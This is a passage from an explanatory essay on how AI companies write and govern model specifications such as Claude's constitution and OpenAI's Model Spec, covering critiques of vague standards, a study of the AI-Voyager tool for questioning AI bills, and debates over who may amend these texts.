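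The legal scholar Yuval Shany regards Claude's constitution as mostly broad standards. Anthropic says it wrote the text mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. Shany replies, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that the company should then have produced a version for the public. Anthropic also describes Claude with words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". A critic in Lawfare thinks this familiar language makes the model easier to trust but distorts what it is. The language is also harder for opponents to contest, since hardly anyone will argue against wisdom.

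Vague law works tolerably because judges apply it in public and give reasons, which become precedents. When a training program applies "most respectful" to a hundred thousand pairs of answers, it also settles what the phrase means, but the public does not see the individual decisions. The examples in OpenAI's Spec partly substitute for case law, a comparison OpenAI itself makes, so it matters if they avoid the difficult cases.

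In March, OpenAI argued that ambiguity does more harm as models grow more capable, and that people cannot debate the limits if the only rule is to be "helpful and safe". In October, its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* stressed that models need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". The two positions are compatible, because no set of rules can cover every case. But critics can learn less from the rules when a company relies more on judgement.

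### A tool for questioning AI laws

Some researchers are building tools to help people find and challenge such gaps, so far in laws about AI. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that holds 3,653 versions of bills, city policies and national strategies. Readers can ask an AI system about a bill, open the passage each answer draws on, switch to the viewpoint of a policymaker or an ordinary citizen, and draft an amendment.

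The team tested the search system on 360 questions that required the system to find the right documents first. It retrieved an average of 83.0% of the relevant passages, compared with 80.5% for the best alternative. In a separate test, where the documents were fixed in advance, it retrieved 99.1%. These figures measure only whether the system found the evidence, so its answers could still be wrong.

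In a small study, 24 people aged 18 to 24 used the website to explore two bills they barely knew, one on hiring software and one on health chatbots. When asked what they would change, most wanted to know how the provisions would work in practice. One saw nothing in the hiring bill to ensure compliance. Another asked what would happen to data after a 60-day retention period, which the chatbot bill left unclear. These specific objections suggest that beginners can help by finding questions that a rule leaves open. However, everyone had the AI's help, so the study cannot show how much they would have noticed without it.

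Participants also trusted the citations without opening many of them. One praised them as a way to cross-check the answers, then admitted, "I have not checked the sources here." The system's suggested questions also influenced what some participants focused on, including the one who asked about the 60 days. An AI system that helps people contest a rule can therefore influence which parts they contest.

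Gaikwad and colleagues think that laws and model specifications both leave unclear how their written principles apply to specific cases. They did not test the website on a company's rules, and their study did not cover the tools for editing a bill and publishing a proposal. No legislature has agreed to consider what users write on the website.

### Who may change the text

At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The public can comment through feedback forms, and OpenAI says that many changes have followed from these comments. When it released the October version, it asked people where they disagreed with the balance it had struck. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI also made clear that it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the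 models. Developers and users choose only within those boundaries. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI said that public input was less likely to change rules with higher authority, so the public has the least influence over the rules that no user can switch off.

Anthropic consulted experts in fields such as law, philosophy and psychology on its 2026 constitution. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) also describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. This was far more members of the public than Anthropic heard from in 2023, but on a different subject. Many users wanted more time for life outside work. Such answers could inform a company's priorities, but they would not help it choose between two versions of a rule.

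All of this is consultation on the ladder that critics of participation use. The companies have some good reasons to keep control. They are legally responsible for their products, they know about misuse that participants have not seen, and a thousand volunteers have no mandate to decide for everyone else. The same could be said of the transplant network's board, but patients and donors sit on it. A user who dislikes a chatbot's rules can change many of its defaults or move to a competitor, which a kidney patient cannot do. These options help with tone and style but do much less for someone worried about how a chatbot affects other people's votes.

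A writer for Lawfare left open whether outside examiners of Claude's constitution would ever have real authority to amend it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz proposes a modest first limit on Anthropic. The company would promise to consult both Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, and the latest Claude Opus model about every change, and to announce publicly whenever it overruled either of them. The public would learn of these disagreements but would still have no say in the outcome.
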